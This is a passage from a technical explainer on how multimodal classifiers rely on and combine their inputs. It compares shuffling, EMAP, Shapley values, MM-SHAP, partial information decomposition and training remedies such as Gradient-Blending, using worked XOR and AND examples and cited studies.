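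A low Perceptual Score doesn't show that an input is uninformative. In one artificial test, a version of the XOR task, each input contained a hidden number, and the label was whether the product of the two numbers was positive. A neural network reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling either input lowered that by about 50 points. Logistic regression, a linear method that can't represent a product, reached 48%, and shuffling didn't lower its accuracy. Both models had the same data, so the difference comes entirely from the models.

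### Swaps within and between labels

A randomly swapped input sometimes comes from a case with the same label. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) separates these swaps from swaps between cases with different labels. In the example with two copies of the answer, accuracy stays at 100% when A is swapped between cases with the same label and falls to 0% when it is swapped between cases with different labels. The 50% accuracy after ordinary shuffling is the average of the two.

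Hu and colleagues' early-fusion network classified the sentiment of tweets with pictures. It lost 97% of its accuracy when a tweet's text was replaced with text from a tweet with a different sentiment label, but none when the replacement came from a tweet with the same label. Swapping the pictures had almost no effect in either case. The network evidently predicted sentiment from the text.

Swaps within a label can do damage when the answer depends on how the inputs fit together. Hu and colleagues also treated two sentences as two modalities. The label was whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Replacing the first sentence cost their early-fusion network about 43% of its accuracy, whether or not the new sentence came from a pair with the same label. A sentence that supports one conclusion seldom supports an unrelated one. (Hu and colleagues also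 divide accuracy between the inputs with Shapley values, a method from game theory.)

Researchers can also create contradictions deliberately. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) combines a text, an image and a sound from three different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments, and asks which option best describes the example. Each option matches exactly one input. The simplest benchmark described in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) pairs a coloured shape with a caption that gives a different colour. *CLASH* (2025) sorts answers to such pairs by whether they match the image, match the text, point out the conflict or do none of these.

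When the inputs contradict each other, the prediction shows which one has more weight in that conflict, as *Beyond Text-Dominance* notes. It doesn't show how much more. If A is +1 and B is −1, the example model computes 0.2 and follows A. It would follow A just as consistently with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, or of 0.99 and 0.01. A model that always follows the text in a conflict may still use the image a great deal when the two agree.

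Shuffling and contradiction both create combinations of inputs that may never occur in real data, a problem that *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) names in its title. In the example, A and B never disagree during training, so the training data doesn't determine what the model should do when they disagree. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) consider unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason and propose several replacements, including a conditional measure, in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*.

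A conditional shuffle would swap B only between cases where A is the same. In the example, B would then never change, so the test would show no reliance on either input. This correctly indicates that B contains nothing that A lacks, but not which input the model uses. Testing how a model handles redundant inputs requires changing one without the other, and the result then describes the model's behaviour on unusual cases.

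### Changes in confidence

Accuracy changes only when the chosen label changes. The example model's result can be turned into a probability by multiplying it by 5 and applying the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The correct label then has a probability of 99.3% with both inputs intact, 88.1% with A blanked, 95.3% with B blanked, and 73.1% when shuffling gives B the wrong value. Accuracy is 100% in all of these cases, but the drops in probability show that the model uses both inputs.

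The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence combines such changes into one number. It is the sum over all labels of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the label's probability before the change and *q* is its probability after. It is zero only if the probabilities stay the same. In the example, with natural logarithms, it is 0.100 for blanking A and 0.028 for blanking B.

Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, use this divergence to track how much a model relies on each source of evidence, such as the image or the text recognised in it, as it learns a series of tasks. They suppress one source at a time and add the KL divergence to a multiple of any increase in the loss on the correct answer. They then convert the totals into shares that sum to one.

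The shares can mislead, because a model that ignored every source would still get equal shares. The gap between shares also depends on the conversion's "temperature" setting. With only the example's KL values, A's share is 52% at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.02.

In a preliminary study with a related measure based only on the increase in loss, Chen and colleagues found that models often kept their accuracy on old tasks while their reliance moved to other sources. Compared with plain training, training a model to imitate its earlier outputs reduced the average drop in accuracy from 2.72% to 1.57%, but raised the share of comparisons showing "hidden drift" from 14.4% to 66.3%. Part of that increase follows from the definition, because hidden drift requires a small drop in accuracy and a method that protects accuracy makes more comparisons eligible.

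### A null result from one architecture

Some researchers remove an input before training and compare the resulting models. This tests whether a particular design benefits from the input, and the result may be the opposite for another design.

Hyakuda and Jing (2026), in *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion*, tried to recognise people by their typing, using a glove that measures finger pressure and hand motion. After three keystrokes, motion alone gave an equal error rate of 2.28%, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the real user. Adding pressure raised this to 4.20% in a network with a single shared stream but lowered it to 0.53% in a network with a separate branch for each input. The single-stream result alone would wrongly suggest that pressure is useless or harmful.

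This happened mostly because of a difference in units, which gave the pressure-level channels much larger values than the others and let them dominate the first shared layer. After Hyakuda and Jing rescaled them, the single-stream network reached 0.69%, statistically indistinguishable from the two-branch network. The study had only one genuine user and nine impostors, so the exact rates may not carry over to other people. But the comparison supports their warning that a null result from one architecture applies only to that architecture and its preprocessing.

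### Falling loss and missing inputs in *UniMod*

*UniMod* reports several of these measurements for the same networks. It fine-tunes a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on two medical tasks, each with 7,000 training and 2,000 test cases. One task is to detect glaucoma from clinical notes and photographs of the back of the eye, and the other is to detect fluid around the lungs from radiology reports and chest X-rays. The team first removed words that gave away the diagnosis, since 98.6% of the eye notes contained "glaucoma".

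The team compared ordinary joint training with its own method, which also trains the network to diagnose from each input alone. The scores below are for glaucoma and use the same ranking measure as Oppelt and colleagues, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Inputs at test time | Ordinary joint training | UniMod |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.716 | 0.850 |
| Image missing | 0.703 | 0.813 |
| Text missing | 0.627 | 0.736 |

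Under ordinary training, the combined loss fell to 0.026, but the image-only loss was 0.774, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. *UniMod* concludes that the network met its training objective without its image encoder becoming diagnostic. But ordinary training never optimizes image-only predictions, so the encoder may have learned useful features that the rest of the network was not trained to use on their own. Freezing the encoder and training a new classifier on its output, as Du and colleagues did, would test whether it had.

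*UniMod* also describes the ordinary network as degrading sharply when either input is missing, but for glaucoma this is true only of the text. Removing the image lowered the network's score by 0.013, and removing the text lowered it by 0.089. UniMod's score fell more in both cases, by 0.037 and 0.114, so the drops alone would make the ordinary network look more robust. UniMod still scored higher with either input missing because it started much higher.

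The collapse did occur on the chest X-rays, where ordinary joint training gave a score of 0.91 for text and 0.33 for images. UniMod reduced this gap from 0.58 to 0.06. However, a score of 0.33 means that the network ranked healthy patients above sick ones two-thirds of the time, so reversing its ranking would give 0.67. With 2,000 test cases, chance can't explain a result so far from 0.5. The image features must have contained information about the disease, which the network used backwards when it had no text.

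### When is relying on one input a fault?

Relying on one input is reasonable if the other adds no useful information. On the tweets that Hu and colleagues studied, a text-only model scored 94.9% and the combined models scored 95.0% to 95.4%, so the pictures added little for those networks.

A classifier can reasonably make the same predictions when its second input is shuffled, even if that input is informative. Suppose that in a two-class task, predictions from input A are right 90% of the time, predictions from input B are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, A is right more than twice as often as B, so the best classifier always follows A and scores 90%, with or without B. But B should still affect the classifier's confidence, because A is right 97% of the time when the two agree and 69% when they disagree. A clinic could use this difference to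 choose which patients to test again, which it could not do with a model that ignored B.

The clearest sign of a fault is a combined model that does worse than a model trained on only one of its inputs. On the glaucoma data, a model trained on both inputs with ordinary joint training scored 0.716, while a model trained on the text alone scored 0.814. The problem was in the training, as it was when Oppelt and colleagues added a pulse measurement.

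Relying heavily on one input can also cause errors that don't show up on the test set, if that input later goes missing or its shortcut stops working. The models 0.6A + 0.4B and 1.0A + 0B both score 100% on ordinary data. If A is missing, the first still scores 100% because it also uses B, while the second falls to chance. If A has the wrong value, both models are wrong, because A outweighs B even in the first.

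In *The Multimodal Paradox*, Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) converted hospital records to text and trained networks on all the inputs to predict two outcomes, whether an emergency patient would be admitted and whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. When they hid inputs at random during testing, performance and fairness both got worse, even with only one or two inputs missing. Because the hiding was random, this measures the damage from incomplete records but does not show which input the networks relied on. One proposed remedy is modality dropout, which leaves inputs out during training as well.

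Their one-input models show why the choice of input matters for fairness. In the intensive-care task, a model given only vital signs identified 69% of the White patients who needed intensive care and 57% of the non-White patients. A combined network that relied mainly on vital signs could inherit that gap. In the admission task, the X-ray model treated the groups almost identically, but only because it predicted admission for practically everyone. It received machine-written descriptions of the X-rays rather than the images and scored 0.513, barely above guessing. A combined network would therefore lose little by ignoring the descriptions, though the X-rays themselves may still be useful.

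How much a model should rely on each input can also vary from case to case. Gat and colleagues tested a network that counts the people in a scene from a picture and a sound recording. Shuffling the sound lowered its score by 3.8 points when the pictures were good and by more when they were poor (the paper reports a drop of 9.9 points, but the two scores it prints differ by only 5.9). The network relied more on the sound when the picture was less useful, and an average over all the pictures would have hidden this difference.

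## How can combining two inputs be told apart from adding up two separate guesses?

A classifier can depend on both of its inputs without combining them. Suppose one part of a skin-cancer model scores the photograph, another part scores the table of patient data, and the model adds the two scores. Shuffling or blanking either input will change some of its predictions, so it uses both. But a given photograph adds the same amount to the total whatever the table contains. The model therefore can't compute XOR, which would require something in the table to reverse the photograph's effect.

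A model that adds up two separate guesses, one from each input, is additive. Its score has the form *f*(A, B) = *g*(A) + *h*(B), where *g* depends only on input A and *h* only on input B. Any model whose score can't be written this way contains an interaction between the inputs.

### The closest additive model

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, proposed a way to remove the interactions from a trained model and see whether its accuracy suffers. They call it the empirical multimodally-additive projection, or EMAP. For a test set of *N* pictures with *N* texts, it works like this:

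1. Run the model on all *N*² pairings of a text with a picture, including pairings that never occurred.
2. For each text, average the model's scores over all the pictures.
3. For each picture, average the scores over all the texts.
4. For each original pair, add its text average to its picture average and subtract the overall mean.

Without the subtraction, the overall mean would count twice. Hessel and Lee prove that the result is the best additive approximation to the model, as measured by squared error over the *N*² pairings.

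For example, suppose a perfect model for the circle tasks outputs +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the four kinds of case are equally common.

| Circle | x1 > x2 | XOR output | XOR after EMAP | AND output | AND after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| no | yes | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| yes | no | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| yes | yes | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |

On XOR, a picture with a circle gets +1 with half of the tables and −1 with the other half, so its average is 0. Every other average is also 0, so the projection gives every pair the same score and its accuracy falls to chance.

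On AND, a picture with a circle averages 0 and one without averages −1. The averages for the table are the same, and the overall mean is −0.5. When both conditions hold, the projection is 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, and in the other three cases it is negative. The projected model therefore predicts every label correctly and still has a balanced accuracy of 1, although no model with a single input can exceed 0.833. A task can therefore require both inputs and still show no loss of accuracy under the additive projection.

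Hessel and Lee count 16 possible rules for two yes-or-no facts, one from each input. An additive score can reproduce 14 of them, including AND, but not XOR or its opposite. The chest X-ray example, where a fever changes what the same finding suggests, doesn't need an interaction either. The finding can add to the scores of both pneumonia and cancer, and the fever can then determine which score is higher. Additive models do worse on longer rules. Hessel and Lee sampled over five million random logical rules with three facts from each input, and an additive model could not reproduce any of them perfectly.

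### What a drop under EMAP proves

The AND model does contain an interaction, even though removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. Subtracting the projection from the original output leaves +0.5 or −0.5 in every row. *MultiViz* (2022), a toolkit for inspecting multimodal models, uses this remainder to measure how much interaction a model has captured. It also offers a test based on second derivatives, which checks whether the effect of a small change in one input depends on the other. This test suits smooth functions, but a network built from the common ReLU units is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even if it computes XOR.

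Whether there is a remainder depends on which output one examines. Suppose a network's score starts at −15 and rises by 10 for a circle and by another 10 when x1 > x2. The score is positive only when both conditions hold, so the network answers every AND question correctly. The score is additive and leaves no remainder, but an interaction appears if the network outputs hard labels instead. Hessel and Lee apply their projection to the network's scores, before they are converted into probabilities.

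The result also depends on how often each feature appears. Suppose circles appear in only 10% of pictures and x1 > x2 in only 10% of rows. With outputs of +1 and −1, the projection for a case with both is −0.8 − 0.8 + 0.98 = −0.62, so it never predicts "yes" and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5, as it does for XOR. The network with the additive score gives the same answers as the original model, but EMAP doesn't change them. A drop in accuracy under EMAP therefore shows that this model's accuracy depends on interactions in its scores, but not that the task needs them.

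EMAP also shares a weakness with shuffling, since both rely on the model's outputs for mismatched pairs, which may never have appeared in training.

### Real tasks with and without interactions

Hessel and Lee first checked EMAP on tasks designed to require interactions. In an artificial task, each example had two hidden lists of 100 numbers, and the label was whether their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) was positive. A neural network scored 99.0% on this task and 53.8% after projection. LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2, the balanced question-answering data, and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA, a similar dataset. The additive part still scored higher than always giving the most common answer, which scored 23.4% on VQA v2 and 18.1% on GQA, and did about as well as a text-only model.

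They then tested models on seven tasks that used social media posts and were not balanced to force a model to combine picture and text. The table compares a linear model, which is additive, with the best of several models that can represent interactions. Scores range from 0 to 100, but the metric differs between tasks.

| Task | Linear model | Best interactive model | The same after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
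| Instagram, author's intent | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram, semiotic relation of picture and caption | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram, contextual relation of picture and caption | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter, what the picture adds to the text | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit, which post is more popular | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter sentiment, 603 posts | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter sentiment, about 4,000 posts | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

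In the last row, the interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, and 4.6 of those points remain after EMAP is applied. The gain must have come mostly from better use of each input separately, since the interactive model, unlike the linear one, can also represent nonlinear patterns within the text or within the picture. Without EMAP, many researchers would have credited the gain to the model's ability to combine text and picture.

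Only the task about what a picture adds to a tweet showed a noticeable loss. On that task, the model and its projection chose the same label in 85.5% of cases, compared with more than 95% on the other six tasks. Even this result needs some caution, because retraining the same model from a different random start gave the same label in only 75.5% of cases.

These results reflect the models at least as much as the tasks. LXMERT could learn interactions, as it had on VQA v2, but Hessel and Lee point out that learning them may take far more examples than a few thousand posts provide. They also suggest the models may not have processed the individual pictures and texts well enough for useful interactions to emerge. They recommend reporting the best model's EMAP score alongside the one-input baselines.

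### Shapley values

EMAP doesn't measure how much each input contributes. For that, several teams use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add, over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Two inputs can arrive in two orders, so the value of A is

*φ*(A) = ½ [*v*(A) − *v*(none)] + ½ [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

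where *v* is what the model achieves with the inputs in brackets. The values of A and B always add up to *v*(A and B) − *v*(none). In the accuracy-based version that Hu and colleagues used for tweets, *v* is an accuracy.

Here, *v* is the best balanced accuracy possible with the available inputs. "Two copies" is the task in which A and B both equal the label.

| Task | Neither input | A only | B only | Both | Value of A | Value of B |
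|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two copies | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values are the same for XOR, where neither input is useful without the other, and for two copies of the same input, where either one makes the other unnecessary. Whenever two inputs play symmetrical roles, each gets half of the gain over chance, however that gain arises.

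The four scores contain this information, but dividing them into shares discards it. The quantity *v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(none) is +0.5 for XOR and −0.5 for the two copies. However, its sign does not reliably indicate interaction. For AND, the quantity is −0.17 with balanced accuracy and +0.25 with ordinary accuracy, where always answering "no" already scores 0.75.

### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, applied Shapley values to the model's output instead of its accuracy. One reason is that a model may use the picture and still answer wrongly, in which case removing the picture can't lower its accuracy. Another concerns models that judge whether a caption fits a picture. If the picture shows a dog and the caption describes a cat, the right answer is "no match". The right answer is still "no match" after the picture is swapped for a random one, so shuffling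 the pictures makes the picture seem irrelevant.

MM-SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each word piece and image patch by masking random subsets of them and recording how the probability of the model's prediction changes. It then adds up the absolute values within each modality. The text share is the text total divided by the total for text and image together.

The text share varied with the model and the task. On questions about pictures, it was 51.5% in LXMERT and 66.7% in a version of ALBEF, another network. When LXMERT judged whether captions fitted their pictures, its text share was 35.5% for matching captions and 62.8% for mismatched ones. The share changed much less when accuracy changed. LXMERT's accuracy on counting fell from 69.2% to 42.6% when the correct numbers became large and the wrong ones small, but its text share only moved from 47.3% to 46.4%.

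Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that LXMERT leans towards the picture, and that Gat and colleagues were mistaken to find a preference for text. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. Parcalabescu and Frank's evidence is an average text share of 41.9% on VALSE, a benchmark of captions with one altered phrase. Gat and colleagues tested question answering, where shuffling the text lowered LXMERT's score by 41.6 points and shuffling the picture lowered it by 32.5. Text accounts for 56% of the combined drop, close to the 51.5% text share that MM-SHAP gives for the same kind of task.

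Dropping the signs causes two problems. Two words that push a prediction up and down by the same amount count as a large text contribution, though together they change nothing. Sampling errors also add up instead of cancelling, because a patch with no influence gets a small positive or negative estimate by chance, and the absolute value of that estimate is always positive. With equal numbers of words and patches, as in these experiments, this would tend to pull the shares towards 50%.

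A balanced share doesn't show that a model combines its inputs well, either. CLIP, which encodes picture and text separately and multiplies the results, had a text share of 50.7% on VALSE. In a simple product where a missing factor counts as zero, each factor gets half of the credit, whatever its value. CLIP's masked inputs are not zeros, but its balance may partly result from this arithmetic.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) later adapted the method to models that write their answers word by word. They tested four 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. The text share for answers on VQA ranged from 85% to 97%. It was 1 to 30 percentage points lower when the models explained their answers, and the drop was larger when the explanation came before the answer. These figures come from 100 examples per dataset. The text also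 included the instructions, and masking those could disrupt an answer without showing how much the model had learned from the picture.

### Dividing information into four parts

Shapley values can't separate XOR from redundant copies, but partial information decomposition can. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced it to give a precise meaning to redundant, unique and synergistic information. It starts from mutual information, *I*(A; Y), the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. There are four unknown parts, the redundancy *R*, the unique parts *U*(A) and *U*(B), and the synergy *S*, and they satisfy three equations:

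- *I*(A and B; Y) = *R* + *U*(A) + *U*(B) + *S*
- *I*(A; Y) = *R* + *U*(A)
- *I*(B; Y) = *R* + *U*(B)

Since no part can be negative, these equations determine every part in the two extreme cases. In XOR, each input alone provides 0 bits and the pair provides 1, so *R* and both unique parts are 0 and *S* is 1. With two copies, each input alone provides the whole bit, so *R* is 1 and the other parts are 0.

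The equations do not give a single solution for AND. The pair provides 0.811 bits and each input alone provides 0.311. If we assume that unrelated inputs can't share information, *R* is 0, each unique part is 0.311 and the synergy is 0.189. The literature quotes 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy for AND, but getting those values requires a further rule for choosing between the solutions.

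*Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) takes that rule from decision-making. An input has unique information only if, for some decision about the label and some set of rewards, a person who knows that input does better than a person who knows the other one. In AND, the circle and the table fact have exactly the same statistical relationship to the label, so they are equally useful for any decision. Neither has unique information, so *R* must be the full 0.311.

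The synergy is calculated by changing which values of A occur with which values of B, while keeping each input's own relationship to the label, until the pair provides as little information about the label as possible. The synergy is the amount of information lost. In the AND example, the "no" cases can be rearranged so that the circle is present exactly when x1 > x2. To keep each input's relationship to the label, a third of the "no" cases must then have both and two-thirds neither. The second input now adds nothing to the first, so the information from the pair falls from 0.811 bits to 0.311, and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

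Other rules give different answers. Suppose each input contains the result of one of two unrelated coin tosses, and the label is the pair of results. Williams and Beer's original measure counts one bit as redundant, although the tosses have nothing in common, while Bertschinger and colleagues' measure counts none. *Computing the Unique Information* (2017) reports that there was no consensus on the right measure, and *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) still warns that the parts depend on which measure is chosen. With three inputs, Williams and Beer's scheme has 18 parts, and *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that they can't all be non-negative if the redundancy measure also treats cases like the two coins correctly.

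### Synergy without an interaction

Data can have synergy even when a model needs no interaction between the inputs to classify it. AND has half a bit of synergy, but an additive score is enough for it. *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) describes how synergy can arise when the inputs share a disturbance unrelated to the label, which leads to a more extreme example. Suppose A is the label, +1 or −1, plus a large random number, and B is that same random number. B alone provides no information about the label, and A alone provides very little. Together they determine it, so nearly the whole bit is synergistic. But A − B recovers the label, and because this score is additive, EMAP would leave it unchanged.

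So high synergy means that a model needs both inputs at once. It doesn't mean that the model has to do more than add.

### Estimating the parts

The probabilities in the circle tasks are easy to tabulate because there are only four kinds of case. In a real dataset, each picture usually occurs once, with one text and one label, so nobody can count how often a particular combination leads to "yes". *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* notes that labelled single inputs plus unlabelled pairs are in general enough only to set limits on the synergy, not to recover it. In XOR, for example, each input looks unrelated to the label and the pairs look like random combinations, so more of this data would not reveal the synergy.

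Liang and colleagues built two estimators. One sorts the features into a limited number of bins or clusters and solves the problem exactly for those. The other trains neural networks to approximate the rearranged data. Both recovered the correct values for AND and XOR. They did less well on artificial data with 50-number hidden vectors, where the team knew the intended values from how it generated the labels. On a dataset meant to have 0.58 bits of redundancy and nothing else, the estimates of redundancy were 0.16 and 0.29 bits. On one meant to have 0.56 bits of synergy and nothing else, the neural estimator gave 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 of redundancy. The estimators identified the largest component correctly each time, but the amounts were far off. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) proposes a newer estimator that may reduce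 these errors.

For VQA v2, an estimated 4.92 of 6.58 bits, or 75%, were synergy. This fits the 30 points that LXMERT lost on VQA v2 under EMAP. For MUStARD, a set of video clips labelled for sarcasm, synergy was again the largest part, at 0.30 bits compared with 0.14 bits of redundancy. Human annotators were less sure about the sarcasm and rated the words alone about as highly as the combination.

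### From the data to the model

All of these numbers describe a dataset and don't depend on any model. To describe a model, Liang and colleagues replace the true labels with the model's predictions and decompose those. By this measure, a network that answers AND questions from the picture alone has unique information, and one that has learned XOR has one bit of synergy. Ten types of network trained on artificial data averaged 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of unique information and 0.21 of synergy, so synergy seems to be the hardest to learn. An additive network captured 0.09 bits of synergy. Tensor fusion, which multiplies every feature of one input by every feature of the other, captured the most, at 0.33. A network that multiplied the features only element by element captured 0.14, so multiplication alone was not enough.

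The unique part also predicted robustness to a missing input to some extent. Accuracy fell most when the missing input had a large unique part in the model's predictions (a correlation of 0.8). When the unique part was close to zero, the drop in accuracy instead increased with synergy.

The decomposition still cannot show which input a network uses when A and B are both copies of the label. A network that uses only A then makes predictions that equal both A and B, so the decomposition gives one bit of redundancy, as it would for a network that uses only B or uses both.

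The amount of computation required has also limited the method's use during training. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a faster solver in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* so they could use the decomposition to schedule each encoder's training.

### Networks with separate terms for interactions

A designer can also build the distinction into the network. *Interpretable Tensor Fusion* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) gives each input its own term in the final score and adds another term for the product of the two inputs' features. Each term's relevance score is the size of its weights after suitable scaling.

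AND and XOR fit this form exactly. Let *c* be +1 if there is a circle and −1 if not, and let *t* be +1 if x1 > x2 and −1 if not. Then XOR is −*ct*, a pure product, and AND is ½(*c* + *t* + *ct* − 1), with equal weights on the picture, the table and the interaction. Deleting the product from these formulas gives the EMAP values in the first table.

The obvious version of this network gives misleading scores, because the product term can reproduce the separate ones. If one of the picture features always equals 1, multiplying it by the table features gives back the table features, so the network can store a plain sum inside its "interaction". Training can even encourage this, depending on how it penalises large weights. Suppose the sum needs a weight of 1 on each input. The separate terms then have relevance scores of 1 and 1, while the product has a single score of √2, about 1.41. A penalty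 on squared weights is the same either way, since 1² + 1² = (√2)². But the method uses an L<sup>p</sup> norm, and for any p below 2 the penalty is smaller for the product. With p = 1, which adds up the scores, the penalty is 2 for the separate terms and 1.41 for the product. Varshneya and colleagues found that the networks they trained on artificial data did give high interaction scores where no interactions existed.

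To fix this, they shift every feature so that its average is zero, rescale it, and only then multiply. A constant feature becomes zero, so its product with any other feature is also zero. They then shift and rescale the product in the same way. Three inputs need a more elaborate correction, because two features that each vary can still multiply to a constant. For example, if both are always +1 or −1 and always equal, their product is always 1.

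According to the corrected scores, much of the prediction on the sarcasm clips comes from interactions, which agrees with the synergy estimate for the same data. But the scores apply only to a network built and trained in this way, so they can't be used to find out how an existing classifier works. And if two inputs are redundant, the scores reflect how training happened to divide the weight between them.

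### What each measure can detect

| Measure | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Score clearly above the one-input ceiling | That predictions depend on both inputs | Whether the model adds or combines them |
| Blanking an input | What the model can still do without it | Whether a drop comes from lost information or from an unfamiliar blank |
| Shuffling an input | Whether accuracy depends on that input | A redundant input that never changes the label; whether the model adds or combines |
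| EMAP | Whether accuracy depends on interactions in the model's scores | Which input matters more; that AND requires both inputs |
| Shapley values of accuracy | Each input's share of the gain over chance | The difference between XOR and two redundant copies |
| MM-SHAP | Each input's share of influence on the output, even for wrong answers | Whether that influence helps; whether the model adds or combines |
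| Partial information decomposition of the data | Whether information about the label is redundant, unique or synergistic | What any trained model does with it; whether an additive model is enough |
| The same applied to a model's predictions | Whether one input is enough to work out the predictions | Which of two redundant inputs the model uses |
| Interpretable tensor fusion | The weight on each input and on their product, in its own network | How a network with a different design works |

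## Why does joint training often settle on one input?

An extra input can't lower the best possible score, but joint training doesn't always reach it. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in the Kinetics video dataset from colour frames, sound and optical flow (a record of the motion between frames). Each of the four combinations of these inputs did worse than its best input did alone.

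| Inputs trained jointly | Joint accuracy (%) | Best single input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and sound | 71.4 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Frames and flow | 71.3 | 72.6 (frames) |
| Sound and flow | 58.3 | 62.1 (flow) |
| All three | 70.0 | 72.6 (frames) |

The network with frames and sound did better than the frames-only network on the training clips but worse on new ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that it overfitted, meaning it learned patterns that hold only in the training data. It had nearly twice as many weights, but the extra weights don't fully explain its worse results on new clips. A version that joined the inputs earlier had 37% fewer weights but beat the frames-only network by only 0.2 points. Dropout gave a lead of 0.3 points, and neither pretraining the encoders nor stopping training early closed the gap.

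Joint training can do better than training on either input alone. On clips labelled with 418 kinds of sound event, a network trained on both sound and video frames reached a mean average precision of 36.5, compared with 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for frames alone. Mean average precision measures how well a network ranks right answers above wrong ones.

### Overfitting at different rates

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to inputs overfitting at different rates, so that no single training schedule suits them all. One encoder may already be memorising the training clips while another is still learning useful patterns. On Kinetics, the sound-only network overfitted most and the frames-only network least.

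They measure this with the overfitting-to-generalisation ratio (OGR). Validation loss is the loss on examples held back from training, and *O* is the gap between validation loss and training loss. Between two points in training,

*OGR = | change in O / fall in validation loss |*

Suppose the training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 and the validation loss from 2.1 to 1.5. The gap between them grows by 0.4 while the validation loss falls by 0.6, so the ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. If the validation loss fell only to 1.9, the gap would grow by 0.8 and the ratio would be 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so most of what the network had learned would be useless on new clips.

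Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each encoder its own classifier alongside the joint one and trains on a weighted sum of all the losses. The weights come from separate trial runs, one for each loss. Each weight is proportional to the fall in validation loss divided by the square of the growth in the gap between training and validation loss. In the example, the weights are proportional to 0.6 / 0.4² and 0.2 / 0.8², so the input that overfits less gets twelve times the weight of the other. The formula is optimal only if the errors from overfitting are uncorrelated between the losses, which Wang and colleagues found roughly true in informal experiments.

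For frames and sound on Kinetics, the method gave a weight of 0.63 to the frames, 0.36 to the joint classifier and only 0.01 to the sound. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, or 75.8% when the team recalculated the weights every few epochs (passes through the training data). Equal weights gave 70.8%, so adding the extra classifiers was not enough. The largest improvements over the frames-only network were on actions such as clapping and laughing, which suggests that the blended network did use the sound. On a set of sports videos, the method recovered the accuracy lost in plain joint training, scoring 62.8% against 60.2%, but frames alone reached 62.7%, so the sound added almost nothing.

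Later comparisons also give mixed results. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning*, found that Gradient-Blending raised accuracy over plain joint training by 1.4 to 5.2 points on three datasets of videos with sound. Huang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Confidence Falls Short*, found gains of 1.0 and 2.7 points on two of those datasets and a loss of 0.3 points on the third.

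Overfitting can explain why a joint network scores badly, but not which input it relies on. A joint network that scores below the frames-only network might be making little use of the sound, or it might be relying on the sound when the frames are more informative.

### One error for both encoders

A common explanation for the neglect of one input starts from the loss that both encoders share. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, consider a network that concatenates sound and video features and passes them to a linear classifier. Each class's score is then the sum of a score from the sound and a score from the video. Training adjusts each encoder to lower the loss, and the gradient sets the size and direction of the adjustment.

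The gradient for each encoder contains the same factor, the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the error for that label is only 0.01, whichever input the confidence came from. Once the network can predict the correct labels confidently from one input, the other encoder gets little further training, even if its features are still poor.

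A small example shows how large the effect can be. The label is +1 or −1, input A is three times the label, and input B equals the label. A network computes *w*A × A + *w*B × B, with both weights starting at zero, and turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function.

Each small training step changes *w*A three times as much as *w*B, because A's values are three times as large. Multiplying the weights by the inputs triples the difference again, so A always contributes nine times as much as B to the total. When the total reaches 5, with 4.5 coming from A, the network gives the right label a probability of 99.3%. For each input, the next table compares the probability that its part of the total gives the right label with the probability it would reach if trained alone for the same number of steps.

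| Input | After joint training | After training alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| B | 62% | 93% |

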